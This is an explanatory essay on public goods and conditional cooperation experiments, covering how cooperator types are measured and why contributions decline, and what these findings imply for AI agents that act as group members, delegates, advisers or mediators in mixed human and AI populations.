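# What conditional cooperation experiments imply for AI agents in mixed populations

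## The public goods game and the places an AI agent can take in it

When many AI assistants share an online service that can handle only so many requests at once, each assistant serves its own user best by sending requests freely, but if most of them do so, the service slows down for every user. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which the choice that is best for each member leaves the group worse off. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game, in which each member of a group keeps tokens or puts them in a shared pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members. A public good here is anything that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) gives the example of an orderly queue, which benefits everybody even though each person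 has a reason to push ahead.

The case of the shared service comes from Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. (An LLM agent is a large language model that is given a description of a situation and chooses actions in it.) In their version, the assistants are anonymous to one another and cannot communicate to agree on fair use. They also decide too quickly and too often for a user to approve each request, so users control little beyond the general instruction they give at the start. Willis and colleagues note a real example, in which crawlers gathering training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a smaller case inside one organisation, where a team of agents shares a pool of credits for an online service. The pool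 refills daily, and no agent has a reason of its own to leave any credits for the others.

People in repeated public goods games usually start by contributing a fair share of their tokens, then contribute less each round. Research so far gives no single answer on whether adding AI agents to the group makes cooperation last or fail. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, conclude from their review that AI neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, report models that point both ways. In some, a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation in a population whose other members adapt. In another, the adapting members cooperate less once the artificial agents seem cooperative enough, which looks like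 exploitation. Much of the effect depends on who else is in the group and what the AI agent is there to do.

### One round of the game

A member's earnings in one round are:

earnings = endowment − own contribution + marginal return × total contributions

The endowment is the number of tokens each member starts with, and the marginal return is what a member gets back from each token they contribute. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and a marginal return of 0.4, as Fehr and Gächter had done. A return of 0.4 is equivalent to multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it equally among the four members.

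Suppose for simplicity that each member contributes everything or nothing. If all four contribute, the pot holds 80 tokens and each member earns 20 − 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one member keeps everything while the other three contribute, the pot holds 60 tokens. That member earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the contributors earn 24 each.

| Members who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each member who keeps all earns | Group total |
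|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each token a member contributes costs that member 1 and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. A member who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them therefore gains 12, going from 32 to 44 if the other three contribute everything, from 24 to 36 if two do, from 16 to 28 if one does, and from 8 to 20 if none do. Game theorists call a choice dominant when it is the best one whatever the others do, and keeping everything is dominant here. But a contributed token also brings 0.4 to each of the other three members. It is worth 1.6 to the group and costs 1, so every token kept makes the group 0.6 poorer. When all four members keep everything, each finishes with 20 instead of the 32 they would have had if all had contributed everything.

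Fehr and Gächter give the general condition for the game to pose a dilemma. The marginal return must be below 1, so that an individual earns more by keeping a token than by contributing it, and the marginal return times the number of members must be above 1, so that the group as a whole earns more when the token is contributed.

Comparing players' earnings within a round overstates the temptation to contribute less. The classroom instructions in CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game* use the same numbers and describe a round in which the group contributes 60 tokens in total. A student who put in 15 of them earns 29, and one who put in 5 earns 39, a gap of 10. But if the first student had put in 5 instead, the pot would have shrunk to 50 and the student would have earned 35, a gain of 6. The temptation remains after one member gives in to it. Two members who keep everything while the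 other two contribute everything still earn 36 each, more than the 32 they would earn under full cooperation. Their earnings fall below 32 if a third member also keeps everything.

Group size also matters, and more so for AI agents than for students in a laboratory. Willis and colleagues double every contribution before sharing it out, so the marginal return is 2 divided by the number of members, or 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. A contribution is worth the same to the group at either size, but in the larger group the contributor gets very little of it back.

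Experimenters often repeat the round, commonly ten times, and tell the members in advance when the game will end. If members care only about their own money and know that the others are the same, repetition doesn't change how they play. They will keep everything in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to contribute in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Real groups play differently because some members care about more than their own money.

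### Types of cooperator

A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more. Regardless of what others do, a free rider contributes nothing and an unconditional contributor contributes a fixed high amount. Fischbacher and colleagues tested 44 students and found that half were conditional cooperators and about 30% were free riders.

These words describe what a member does, not why. A person may match the others out of a sense of fairness, while a program may match them because somebody wrote that rule. Yasseri and colleagues are careful to distinguish a machine's response to what others do from a person's reading of that response as a sign of obligation. An LLM agent's behaviour may also change with its instructions. Willis and colleagues, for example, ask each model for strategies under a selfish instruction and under a collective one. A type therefore applies to a model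 together with its instructions, and classifying the model alone could mislead.

### Two related games, and a caution about shared services

Some of the evidence on people and machines comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects, meaning chooses selfishly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the order of the payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator earns most, two cooperators earn the next most, two defectors earn less than that, and a player who cooperates against a defector earns least. Defecting is dominant, yet both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. A public goods game with two members has the same structure. If each member has 20 tokens and contributes either all or none of them, with a marginal return of 0.75, the four payoffs in the same order are 35, 30,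 20 and 15.

Results from pairs do not automatically carry over to groups. In a pair, a player can follow tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, so any retaliation falls only on the partner who defected. In a group of four, a member who stops contributing because of one free rider also lowers the earnings of the two who did contribute.

The collective-risk game adds a target. Members contribute from their endowments over several rounds, and if the group's contributions fall short of the target, the members risk losing whatever they kept. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, describes the original experiment, in which groups of students played ten rounds and a group that fell short faced a 90% chance of losing everything that was left. Half of the groups reached the target. Keeping everything is no longer dominant in this game, because one member's contribution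 can decide whether the group reaches the target. In the simplified version that Willis and colleagues use, a member who keeps a token earns 1 from it, and everyone earns 2 if at least half of the members contribute. When the group needs exactly one more contributor, a member earns 2 by contributing and 1 by keeping the token.

The shared service described at the beginning is a third kind of problem, a commons, in which members take from a resource instead of giving to a pot. Using less of the resource is the equivalent of contributing. The public goods game is still a useful model, but the temptation differs. In the game above, the temptation not to contribute is always 12 tokens. In a commons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, heavy users gain most from everyone else's restraint, so the temptation to overuse grows as restraint spreads. Overuse of a commons may also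 have lasting effects. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies four LLM agents that draw on a shared electricity reserve, where too much use today leaves less for tomorrow. By contrast, a service that only slows down under load recovers when the requests stop.

Not every failure around a shared service is a failure to cooperate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had LLM agents choose between two simulated servers. Groups built on each of the five models left capacity unused, even after the agents had shared evidence of what was available. The difficulty was spreading demand across the servers, which neither more generous agents nor punishment for greedy ones would have fixed.

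### Member, delegate, adviser, mediator

An AI agent can enter a public goods game in four ways, which differ in who makes the decision and who receives the money.

An AI member holds a place in the group and makes its own contribution. In the experiment reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played in groups with a program that followed a fixed strategy, and the experimenters labelled it as either a human or an AI. Varying the label is useful because, as Yasseri and colleagues report, people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, a shortfall researchers call the machine penalty.

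A delegate decides on behalf of a person, the principal, who receives the payoff. The assistants that share the rate-limited service are delegates. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as the AI deciding while the human observes, and gives agent products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as everyday examples. The principal may pick a ready-made agent or set the agent's rule in advance. Han and colleagues regard such delegation as a commitment, because the principal cannot react in anger halfway through the game.

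An adviser proposes a contribution and the person decides. Most chatbots work this way by default, because the user can accept, edit or ignore the answer. Zhu and colleagues also test what they call a coach, which waits for the person's proposal and then criticises it. For most purposes a coach is a kind of adviser, because the person still makes the final decision.

A mediator in a public goods game is a third party that makes contributions on behalf of the members who choose to join it. It follows a rule that all members know in advance, and the rule can make those contributions depend on how many have joined. A delegate, by contrast, acts for one principal, and the other members may not know its instructions.

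The same model can fill any of these places, but its behavior in one is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. For example, a model that contributes generously as a member may keep everything as a delegate if its principal wants it to.

A mixed population contains either people and AI agents, or AI agents that differ in model or instructions. A thousand AI assistants with no people among them can be a mixed population if their users chose different models or gave them different instructions. But the number of agents can overstate how mixed a population is. Han and colleagues observe that researchers who model such populations typically treat the artificial agents as independent, while real ones may belong to one company or represent one interest group, and act together.

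### The decisions in order

Someone deciding how an AI agent should behave in such a group, or judging what it will do there, has to work through several practical steps in order. For example, it makes little sense to choose a contribution rule before knowing who is in the group, because a rule that encourages conditional cooperators is wasted on free riders. Each step also raises the question of how far the results of experiments with people apply to LLM agents.

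1. Find out which types of cooperator the group contains.
2. Predict whether contributions will hold or decline.
3. Test how the language-model agent contributes.
4. Choose a contribution rule for an AI member among people.
5. Check what changes when many of the members are AI agents.
6. Decide whether people should delegate their contributions to an agent or only take its advice.
7. Decide whether members may punish one another, which means paying a cost to reduce another member's earnings.
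8. Make sanctions work when some of the members are AI agents.
9. Decide whether to offer an AI mediator to those who want to join it.

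## Finding out which types of cooperator a group contains

A single round of the public goods game doesn't reveal anyone's type. A member who contributes nothing may be a free rider or a conditional cooperator who expects the others to contribute nothing. Experimenters usually tell the two apart with the strategy method, in which each person states what they would contribute at every possible average contribution of the others, knowing that any of these answers may decide real earnings. The full set of answers is called the person's contribution schedule.

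### How the strategy method works

Fischbacher and colleagues ran the version that most later researchers copied. Their subjects were 44 undergraduates at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. The procedure had four steps.

1. The students read the instructions and answered ten control questions about the payoffs. All of them got all ten right.
2. Each student made an unconditional choice, a contribution between 0 and 20 tokens, without knowing what the others had chosen.
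3. Each student filled in a table of 21 rows, one for every average (rounded to a whole token) that the other three might contribute, and wrote their own contribution in each row.
4. A participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. For that member the table counted, and for the other three the unconditional choice counted.

Suppose the four members choose 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens unconditionally, and the die picks the member who chose 10. The other three average 6. If the picked member wrote 5 in the row for 6, they contribute 5 instead of 10. The pot holds 23 tokens and each member receives 9.2 from it, so the picked member earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2.

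Each student's table had a one in four chance of counting, and any row could be the one used, so a careless answer could cost money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to contribute in the hope of influencing later rounds. A student who understood the game and cared only about their own earnings would have written 0 in all 21 rows, because keeping everything earned the most whatever the others contributed.

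### From schedules to types

The schedules below are invented examples. The last column gives the number of students in Zurich whose real schedules had that shape.

| Type | Others average 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, exact match | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Conditional cooperator, looser match | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
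| Hump-shaped | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional contributor | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Six students (14%) had hump-shaped schedules. They nearly matched the others' contributions up to about 10 tokens, then contributed less and less as the others contributed more. Of the three remaining students, one contributed a single token in every row and two had no clear pattern.

Most conditional cooperators contributed somewhat less than the others' average, which Fischbacher and colleagues describe as a self-serving bias. Only 11.9% of the entries in these cooperators' tables were above that average. The bias matters for prediction because a group's contributions can fall over time if each member gives slightly less than the others did.

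Real schedules are often messier than these examples, and the shares depend on the rule for sorting them. Fischbacher and colleagues used a statistical test of whether a schedule rises, and picked out the hump shapes by eye. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications and found that researchers had not applied the criteria consistently, so they proposed a refined set. Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, spell out the rules:

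- A free rider has 0 in every row.
- An unconditional contributor has the same amount, above 0, in every row.
- A conditional cooperator's entries rise and never fall, or have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the others' average. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.)
- A hump-shaped schedule rises to a peak and then falls, or comes close to doing so by the same kind of correlation test.
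- Everything else goes into a residual category.

A schedule that meets both the conditional and the hump-shaped definitions counts as conditional only if its last entry is higher than the average of the whole schedule. For example, a member who matches the others up to 15 tokens and then contributes one token less in each further row, ending at 10, is a conditional cooperator because the schedule averages about 8.6. If the contribution instead drops by two tokens a row and ends at 5, the average is about 7.9 and the schedule counts as hump-shaped.

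Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, instead compare each schedule with five model schedules: contributing nothing, half the others' average, exactly the others' average, always 10, and always 20. They assign each member to the nearest model, measured by adding up the differences over all 21 rows. Someone who contributes a fifth of the others' average is 42 tokens away from contributing nothing and 63 away from contributing half the average, so this method groups them with the selfish members. Under Thöni and Volk's rules, the same person would be a conditional cooperator. When Fallucchi and colleagues re-sorted the 44 Zurich students' schedules, the selfish group grew from 30% to 43%.

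### How well the shares hold up

In Thöni and Volk's combined data on more than 7,000 people, conditional cooperation is the most common pattern, free riding is frequent, and contributing a fixed amount above the minimum is very rare. An AI member programmed to contribute generously whatever others contribute would therefore behave unlike almost all human group members.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) gives the average share of conditional cooperators in that review as 62%. Individual studies vary widely. At the upper end, Eichenseer and Moser's *Conditional cooperation* (2019) found 79% among American online workers, close to the 81% that an earlier study reported for a US sample.

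| Source | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44, Zurich | 50% | 30% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues | 148, Norwich | 53% | 22% |
| Katuščák and Miklánek | 191, Prague | 58% | 12% |
| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* | 845, Lausanne | 76% | 10% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232, United States, online | 79% | 14% |

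These figures aren't directly comparable across countries. The Zurich and Norwich figures are based on the original test, and the other three on Thöni and Volk's rules. The marginal return in Prague was also 0.75 instead of 0.4, which made contributing cheaper.

The differences still matter when guessing the make-up of a particular group. If 10% of people are free riders, about a third of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one. If 30% are, about three quarters do. Published shares are a starting point for a large population, but they are little help in working out which types a particular group of four contains.

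A person's type is moderately stable over time. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reviews the repeat tests. In one, half of the participants kept the same strategy on all three occasions over five months. In another, about 60 to 66% were stable after four months. In a third, with five repetitions, only 37% chose the same strategy every time, though 69% of those who had conditionally cooperated in any of the first four games did so again in the fifth. Two other studies found that conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

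Types are much less stable when the payoffs change. Baader and colleagues had 290 people play eight versions of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other replies. Everyone stated how they would reply to cooperation and to defection. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points each, but defecting against a cooperator paid 600 in some versions and 800 in others. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across versions, and more than 70% of people changed their strategy at least once. People cooperated conditionally more often when defecting would gain them less and when it would hurt the first player more. A person's type in one game therefore only weakly predicts how they will behave in a game with different payoffs.

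Schedules also have to predict what people contribute in the ordinary game. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* criticizes the method but accepts that its results often correlate with those contributions. In Norwich, members whose schedules closely matched the others' contributions gave about 6 tokens in their unconditional choice, while members with selfish schedules gave less than 1.

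### Fairness or confusion?

A rising schedule could come from a selfish person who has misunderstood the game, although researchers usually interpret it as a willingness to give up money for the sake of fairness. Many participants wrongly believe that their most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute, which gives them a selfish reason to match.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested the idea by having people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. The participants divided into the same types as people who play with other people. The early studies of this kind had only 40 and 72 participants. The Lausanne experiment repeated the test with 845, each of whom filled in one schedule for a group of people and another for a group with three computers that would contribute random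 amounts. Before the computer game, they had to click a button confirming that they understood who was in the group.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, as a share of the endowment | 34% | 30% |

Only 7% of the participants matched other people and contributed nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness should. This criterion is strict, since it excludes anyone who merely contributed less to computers. But the average contribution was only about a tenth lower with computers than with people, so fairness alone wouldn't explain the results under a looser criterion either. People who have learned to match others in daily life may also match computers out of habit, and the Lausanne data can't be used to distinguish habit from confusion.

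In Katuščák and Miklánek's experiment, the other three members were always people, and they received the money. The researchers changed only the source of the number that the participant responded to. The slope in the table is how much more a participant contributed, on average, for each extra token in that number.

| The participant responds to the average of... | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
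|---|---|---|
| what the other members chose | 0.495 | 58% |
| what strangers chose, used as the other members' contributions | 0.492 | 56% |
| random numbers, used as the other members' contributions | 0.440 | 53% |
| random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | 0.322 | 41% |

About two thirds of the original slope remains in the last row, where the number gives no information about anybody. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this part to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to move towards any number one is shown. Most of the rest is the difference between the last two rows, which they attribute to a dislike of unequal earnings. Returning a kindness explains almost none of the slope, since it made no difference whether the other members had chosen their contributions themselves. In a follow-up, each participant saw only one version, so nobody could mix them up. The share that remained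 was then 59%, and 45% among participants who clearly understood the instructions. The published version of *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (2022) gives this share as at least 40%.

Defenders of the fairness account have tried to remove participants' confusion to see whether the matching disappears. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes an experiment in which some participants were explicitly told which strategies maximise their own income and the group's. The information had no significant effect on their schedules or on their contributions in a repeated game. Wang and colleagues made participants answer a quiz correctly before continuing, and reported that at most 4% then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of the participants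 in one of Wang's two studies still got Burton-Chellew's comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. If so, explaining the payoffs is not enough to make people understand them, and the unchanged schedules are weaker evidence for the fairness account than they seem.

Fallucchi and colleagues changed the payoffs instead, so that blind matching would be an obvious mistake. In one of their games, each further token a member keeps is worth less than the one before. After 13 tokens, keeping another is worth less than the £0.40 that a contributed token returns, so even a selfish member should contribute the other 7. Matching contributions below 7 is therefore wasteful. If the others contribute 2 each, for example, a member who copies them earns £0.75 less than by contributing 7, and costs each of the others £2. Matching contributions above 7 also lowers the member's own earnings, but it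 benefits the group.

In the standard game, 27% of the participants had closely matched the others' contributions. In the modified games, these participants typically contributed the amount that maximized their own earnings when the others gave little, and matched the others when they gave more. Only four of the 148 participants systematically made wasteful choices in all three modified games. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that the close matchers understand the game and follow a social norm. A dislike of unequal earnings doesn't explain the pattern well, because only an extreme dislike would produce exact matching, and it would also produce matching when the others gave little.

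This is the best evidence that some conditional cooperation is deliberate, but it covers only part of the group. Members who had contributed about half the others' average were hard to distinguish from selfish members in two of the three modified games. The display also labelled every token with what it would earn in each use, which probably made the game easier to understand than the original table. A reasonable reading is that perhaps a quarter of people match others' contributions on purpose and know what it costs them, while many of the other rising schedules owe a good deal to confusion, habit or anchoring.

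Baader and colleagues add some evidence that people really do care about others. In a second experiment with 64 different sets of payoffs, they estimated how much weight each person gave to the other player's earnings, after allowing for random error. The weight was clearly positive for about two thirds of those who moved second.

The same dispute extends to why contributions decline in repeated games. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* attributes the decline mainly to people learning from their own payoffs, but Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) found that simple learning could not produce the decline.

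### What each reading implies for people who face AI members

If people match others' contributions because they are confused or drawn to the number they are shown, they should match an AI member about as readily as a person, even when it is labelled as an AI. A generous AI member would raise other people's contributions at first, but the effect should fade as people learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens.

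If people match contributions because they dislike unequal earnings, it matters who receives the AI's money. They would have a reason to match a delegate, whose principal is paid like any other member, but little reason to match an AI member whose earnings go to nobody. If people are following a norm, their response depends on whether they regard an AI's contribution as an example of what members ought to do. This doesn't matter to someone who matches out of confusion, but someone who matches deliberately might decide that a program's behaviour creates no obligation.

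The Lausanne computers represented no one, like an AI member without a principal. In Katuščák and Miklánek's experiment, a computer drew random contributions but people received the payoffs, which is closer to delegation. In both cases people responded to the machine's numbers almost as strongly as to human choices. However, these computers drew numbers at random, and nobody presented them as intelligent or as acting for someone. The results make it plausible that people will match AI members' contributions in a first encounter, but they don't show that people will keep doing so.

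### When a full schedule is out of reach

Filling in 21 rows takes time, and few organisations could ask their staff or users to do it. The shortest tested substitute is the sequential prisoner's dilemma, which needs only three answers from each person: what they would do when moving first, and how they would reply to cooperation and to defection. Someone who cooperates only in reply to cooperation is a conditional cooperator, and someone who defects in both cases is selfish. Eichenseer and Moser gave 232 people both this test and the full 21-row schedule.

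Of the 134 people whom the short test identified as conditional cooperators, 93% were also conditional cooperators on the full schedule, but so were 79% of all participants. The label "selfish" was much less reliable. Of the 78 people who received it, only 27 were free riders on the full schedule, and 44 were conditional cooperators. However, the short test missed only five of the 32 free riders.

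When the two tests disagree, it isn't clear which is wrong. Eichenseer and Moser suggest that confused people may look cooperative on the longer and harder test. If so, the short test might be more accurate. Until someone settles this, treating the two results as a range is safest. In their sample, the range for the share of selfish members would be 14% to 34%.

Another option is to ask members what they expect the others to contribute and compare that with what they contribute themselves. *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group‐based cooperation* used this comparison to interpret its groups of participants. The most generous participants contributed on average 5.6 more than they expected from the others, so they weren't just matching a high expectation. The comparison fails for pessimists, because a member who expects nothing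 and contributes nothing could be either a free rider or a conditional cooperator. Only asking what they would contribute in a more generous group would show which.

A compromise is to ask for only three of the schedule's 21 rows, those where the others contribute an average of 0, 10 and 20 tokens. A free rider answers 0 each time, a conditional cooperator's answers rise, and a hump-shaped contributor's answers rise and then fall. The short prisoner's dilemma cannot detect this last pattern. A careless answer is more likely to distort the result with three rows than with 21, so borderline cases deserve a second test.

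The payoffs in any of these tests should resemble those of the real situation, because so many people change strategy when the stakes change. It also helps to ask members which contribution would earn them the most if the others contributed 0, and then if the others contributed 20. In the standard game the answer is 0 both times. A member who gives two different answers may be matching the others by mistake, and may stop once they understand the payoffs. A language model can easily fill in all 21 rows, so these shortcuts are mainly for the people in the group.

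## Predicting whether contributions will hold or decline

Contributions in a repeated public goods game can fall even in a group with no free riders, because most conditional cooperators give somewhat less than they expect the others to give. Someone who knows the members' contribution schedules and has some idea of what they expect from one another can predict roughly how fast contributions will fall, and how one very generous or very selfish member will affect the decline.

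### How schedules and expectations produce the decline

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich fill in a contribution schedule and play ten rounds of the ordinary game, with the same group size and payoffs as Fischbacher and colleagues. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. In each round, the students also stated what they expected the other three group members to contribute on average, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Three sessions began with the schedule, and the other three began with the ten rounds.

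A person's schedule and stated expectation together predict their contribution in each round. If someone expects the others to average 8 tokens and wrote 5 in the schedule's row for 8, the predicted contribution is 5 tokens.

Contributions and expectations fell in all six sessions. Contributions averaged about 8 tokens in the first round and then fell by about 0.64 tokens a round. To explain this, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated two equations. The first describes how people revise their expectations:

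new expectation = 0.415 × others' last average + 0.569 × old expectation + 0.118

People move a little less than halfway from what they expected to what they saw. Someone who expected 10 and saw the others average 6 would next expect about 8.3. The second equation describes what people then contribute:

contribution = 0.242 × schedule's prediction + 0.666 × expectation − 0.473

If this person's schedule has a 5 in the row for 8, the equation gives a contribution of about 6.3, between the schedule's 5 and the 8.3 expected from the others. If schedules predicted contributions perfectly, the first weight would be 1 and the second 0. Leaving out the 10% of students whose schedules fitted no type raises the schedule's weight to 0.443, and to 0.614 in the last five rounds. So people at first contribute more than their schedules predict, then move closer to them. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest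 that some may contribute early on to keep everyone's expectations up.

Either equation could explain the decline. People might expect others to give less each round, whatever they see, or they might keep giving less than they expect others to give. To find out which, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds several times, replacing real behaviour in one equation or the other with an idealised version.

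| Simulated members contribute... | ...and expect | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| exactly what they expect from others | a repeat of the last round | stay at 8 |
| exactly what they expect from others | what the first equation gives | stay about level |
| partly by their own schedules | a repeat of the last round | fall much faster than in reality |
| partly by their own schedules | what the first equation gives | closely follow the real decline |
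| partly by one average schedule, the same for all | what the first equation gives | fall almost as in reality, but level off near the end |

Contributions fall because people don't fully match what others give, and expectations fall as a result. The claim that free riders aren't needed for the decline is based on the last row, where every member has the same rising schedule (0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token of the others' average) and the decline barely changes. But that schedule is an average over all 140 students, including the 23% who were free riders, whose zeros make it flatter. Contributions in a group of only conditional cooperators should therefore decline more slowly than this simulation suggests, though they should still decline unless members match exactly.

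The rival explanation for the decline is that people learn that keeping tokens pays. If ten rounds had taught them that, the students who played first should have written more selfish schedules afterwards. Of roughly 70 students in each order, 18 of those who played first wrote all zeros, compared with 14 of those who wrote their schedules first, and the schedules overall did not differ significantly. Fischbacher and Gächter also point to an earlier experiment by the economist James Andreoni, in which contributions recovered when the game restarted. People who had learned to keep everything would have had no reason to start contributing again. Some learning may still have occurred, but both results make it hard to attribute the whole decline to learning.

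These forecasts work much better for groups than for individuals. The simulation in the fourth row follows the session averages closely, but the correlation between students' average contributions in the schedule and in the ten rounds was only 0.40.

### A model to work by hand

A simpler model is enough to compare groups. Suppose each conditional cooperator contributes 10 of 20 tokens in the first round, and in each later round contributes 0.8 times the other three members' average contribution in the previous round. The unconditional contributor always contributes 20.

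The figure of 0.8 is close to what people did in Zurich. Putting the average schedule into the second equation above gives a contribution of about 0.77 times the expectation, minus a quarter of a token.

The table shows what each conditional cooperator contributes.

| Group of four | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 conditional cooperators | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
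| 3 conditional cooperators, 1 free rider | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 3 conditional cooperators, 1 unconditional contributor | 10 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| 2 conditional cooperators, 1 unconditional contributor, 1 free rider | 10 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

In the first group, everyone sees an average of 10 and gives 8, then sees 8 and gives 6.4, so contributions fall by a fifth each round. In the second group, each conditional cooperator sees two others giving 10 and one giving nothing, an average of 6.7, and gives 5.3. Their contributions then fall by almost half each round. By the fifth round, they give so little that an observer would find it hard to tell them from the free rider.

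The unconditional contributor stops the decline because part of what the others see never shrinks. The conditional cooperators settle at the amount that reproduces itself. If two of the others give 11.4 and one gives 20, the average is 14.3, and 0.8 times that is 11.4 again. For any group of this kind the resting point is:

resting contribution = 20 × slope × U ÷ (N − 1 − slope × (C − 1))

In the formula, N is the number of members, U the number of unconditional contributors, C the number of conditional cooperators, and the slope is 0.8. A single unconditional contributor has far less influence in a large group. With one unconditional contributor and 63 conditional cooperators, the formula gives 1.2 tokens. An AI member with a fixed rule would enter the calculation in the same way, provided that people respond to it as they do to a person.

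The results depend heavily on the slope. If people give only half of what they last saw others give, the contributions of four conditional cooperators halve each round. If one of the four is instead an unconditional contributor, the other three settle at 5 tokens rather than 11.4. If there is also a free rider, the remaining two settle at 4. If people match exactly what they last saw, four conditional cooperators stay at 10 throughout the game, and one unconditional contributor gradually draws the other three up to 20.

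Two of the model's other assumptions are false. One is that people expect others to repeat what they did in the last round, when real people revise their expectations gradually. If they put a weight of 0.4 on what they last saw and 0.6 on their old expectation, the four conditional cooperators' contributions fall by 8% a round instead of 20%, and they still give 4.7 tokens in round ten. Gradual revision slows the change in contributions but doesn't alter the levels at which they settle.

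The model also has people give nothing when the others give nothing. Adding a small fixed amount to each person's contribution changes the level the group settles at. If each member gives 2 tokens plus 0.8 times the others' average, a group of four whose members start by giving 10 tokens each will keep giving 10. The amount members would give when others give little can therefore matter as much as how steeply their contributions rise with the others' average.

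### One generous member

In *Suckers or Saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) studied consistent contributors, group members who contribute in every round. They first analyzed two datasets collected by other researchers. In the first, 9 of 35 four-person groups had at least one consistent contributor over six rounds. The other members of those groups contributed in 1.96 of the last four rounds on average, compared with 1.34 for members of the remaining groups. In the second, 108 economics students played ten rounds over a month and could contribute any part of their endowment. Those with a consistent contributor in their group gave 30% of their tokens in the last six rounds, while those without one gave 13%.

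These comparisons cannot establish that consistent contributors make groups more cooperative. A conditional cooperator in a generous group will also contribute in every round, so the cooperative group may have produced the consistent contributor. Weber and Murnighan therefore ran two experiments in which one of the four group members was a confederate who contributed in all 20 rounds. Each member chose between contributing everything and nothing, at a marginal return of about 0.67, and could see every member's past choices, identified by member number.

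In the first of these experiments, people contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds if their group contained the confederate, and in 7.0 if it did not. In the second, people contributed 12.3 times when the experimenters described the confederate as a doctoral student, 9.7 times when they described the confederate as a part-time secretary, and 4.0 times in groups without a consistent contributor.

The gaps look larger than they should because Weber and Murnighan excluded control groups in which a real participant had contributed consistently or nearly so, one in the first experiment and five out of nine in the second. These were the most cooperative control groups, and they had ended up in the control condition by chance. With everyone included, a rough recalculation gives 9.5 contributions against 8.3 in the first experiment and 11 against 9 in the second. The effect is still in the direction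 the model predicts, but it amounts to one or two extra contributions per person over 16 rounds, based on a small number of groups.

All the participants grouped with the generous secretary ranked the secretary as the least influential member, even though these participants contributed more than people in the control groups used as the published comparison. The difference between the doctoral student and the secretary also shows that the effect of the same behaviour can depend on who people think is behind it.

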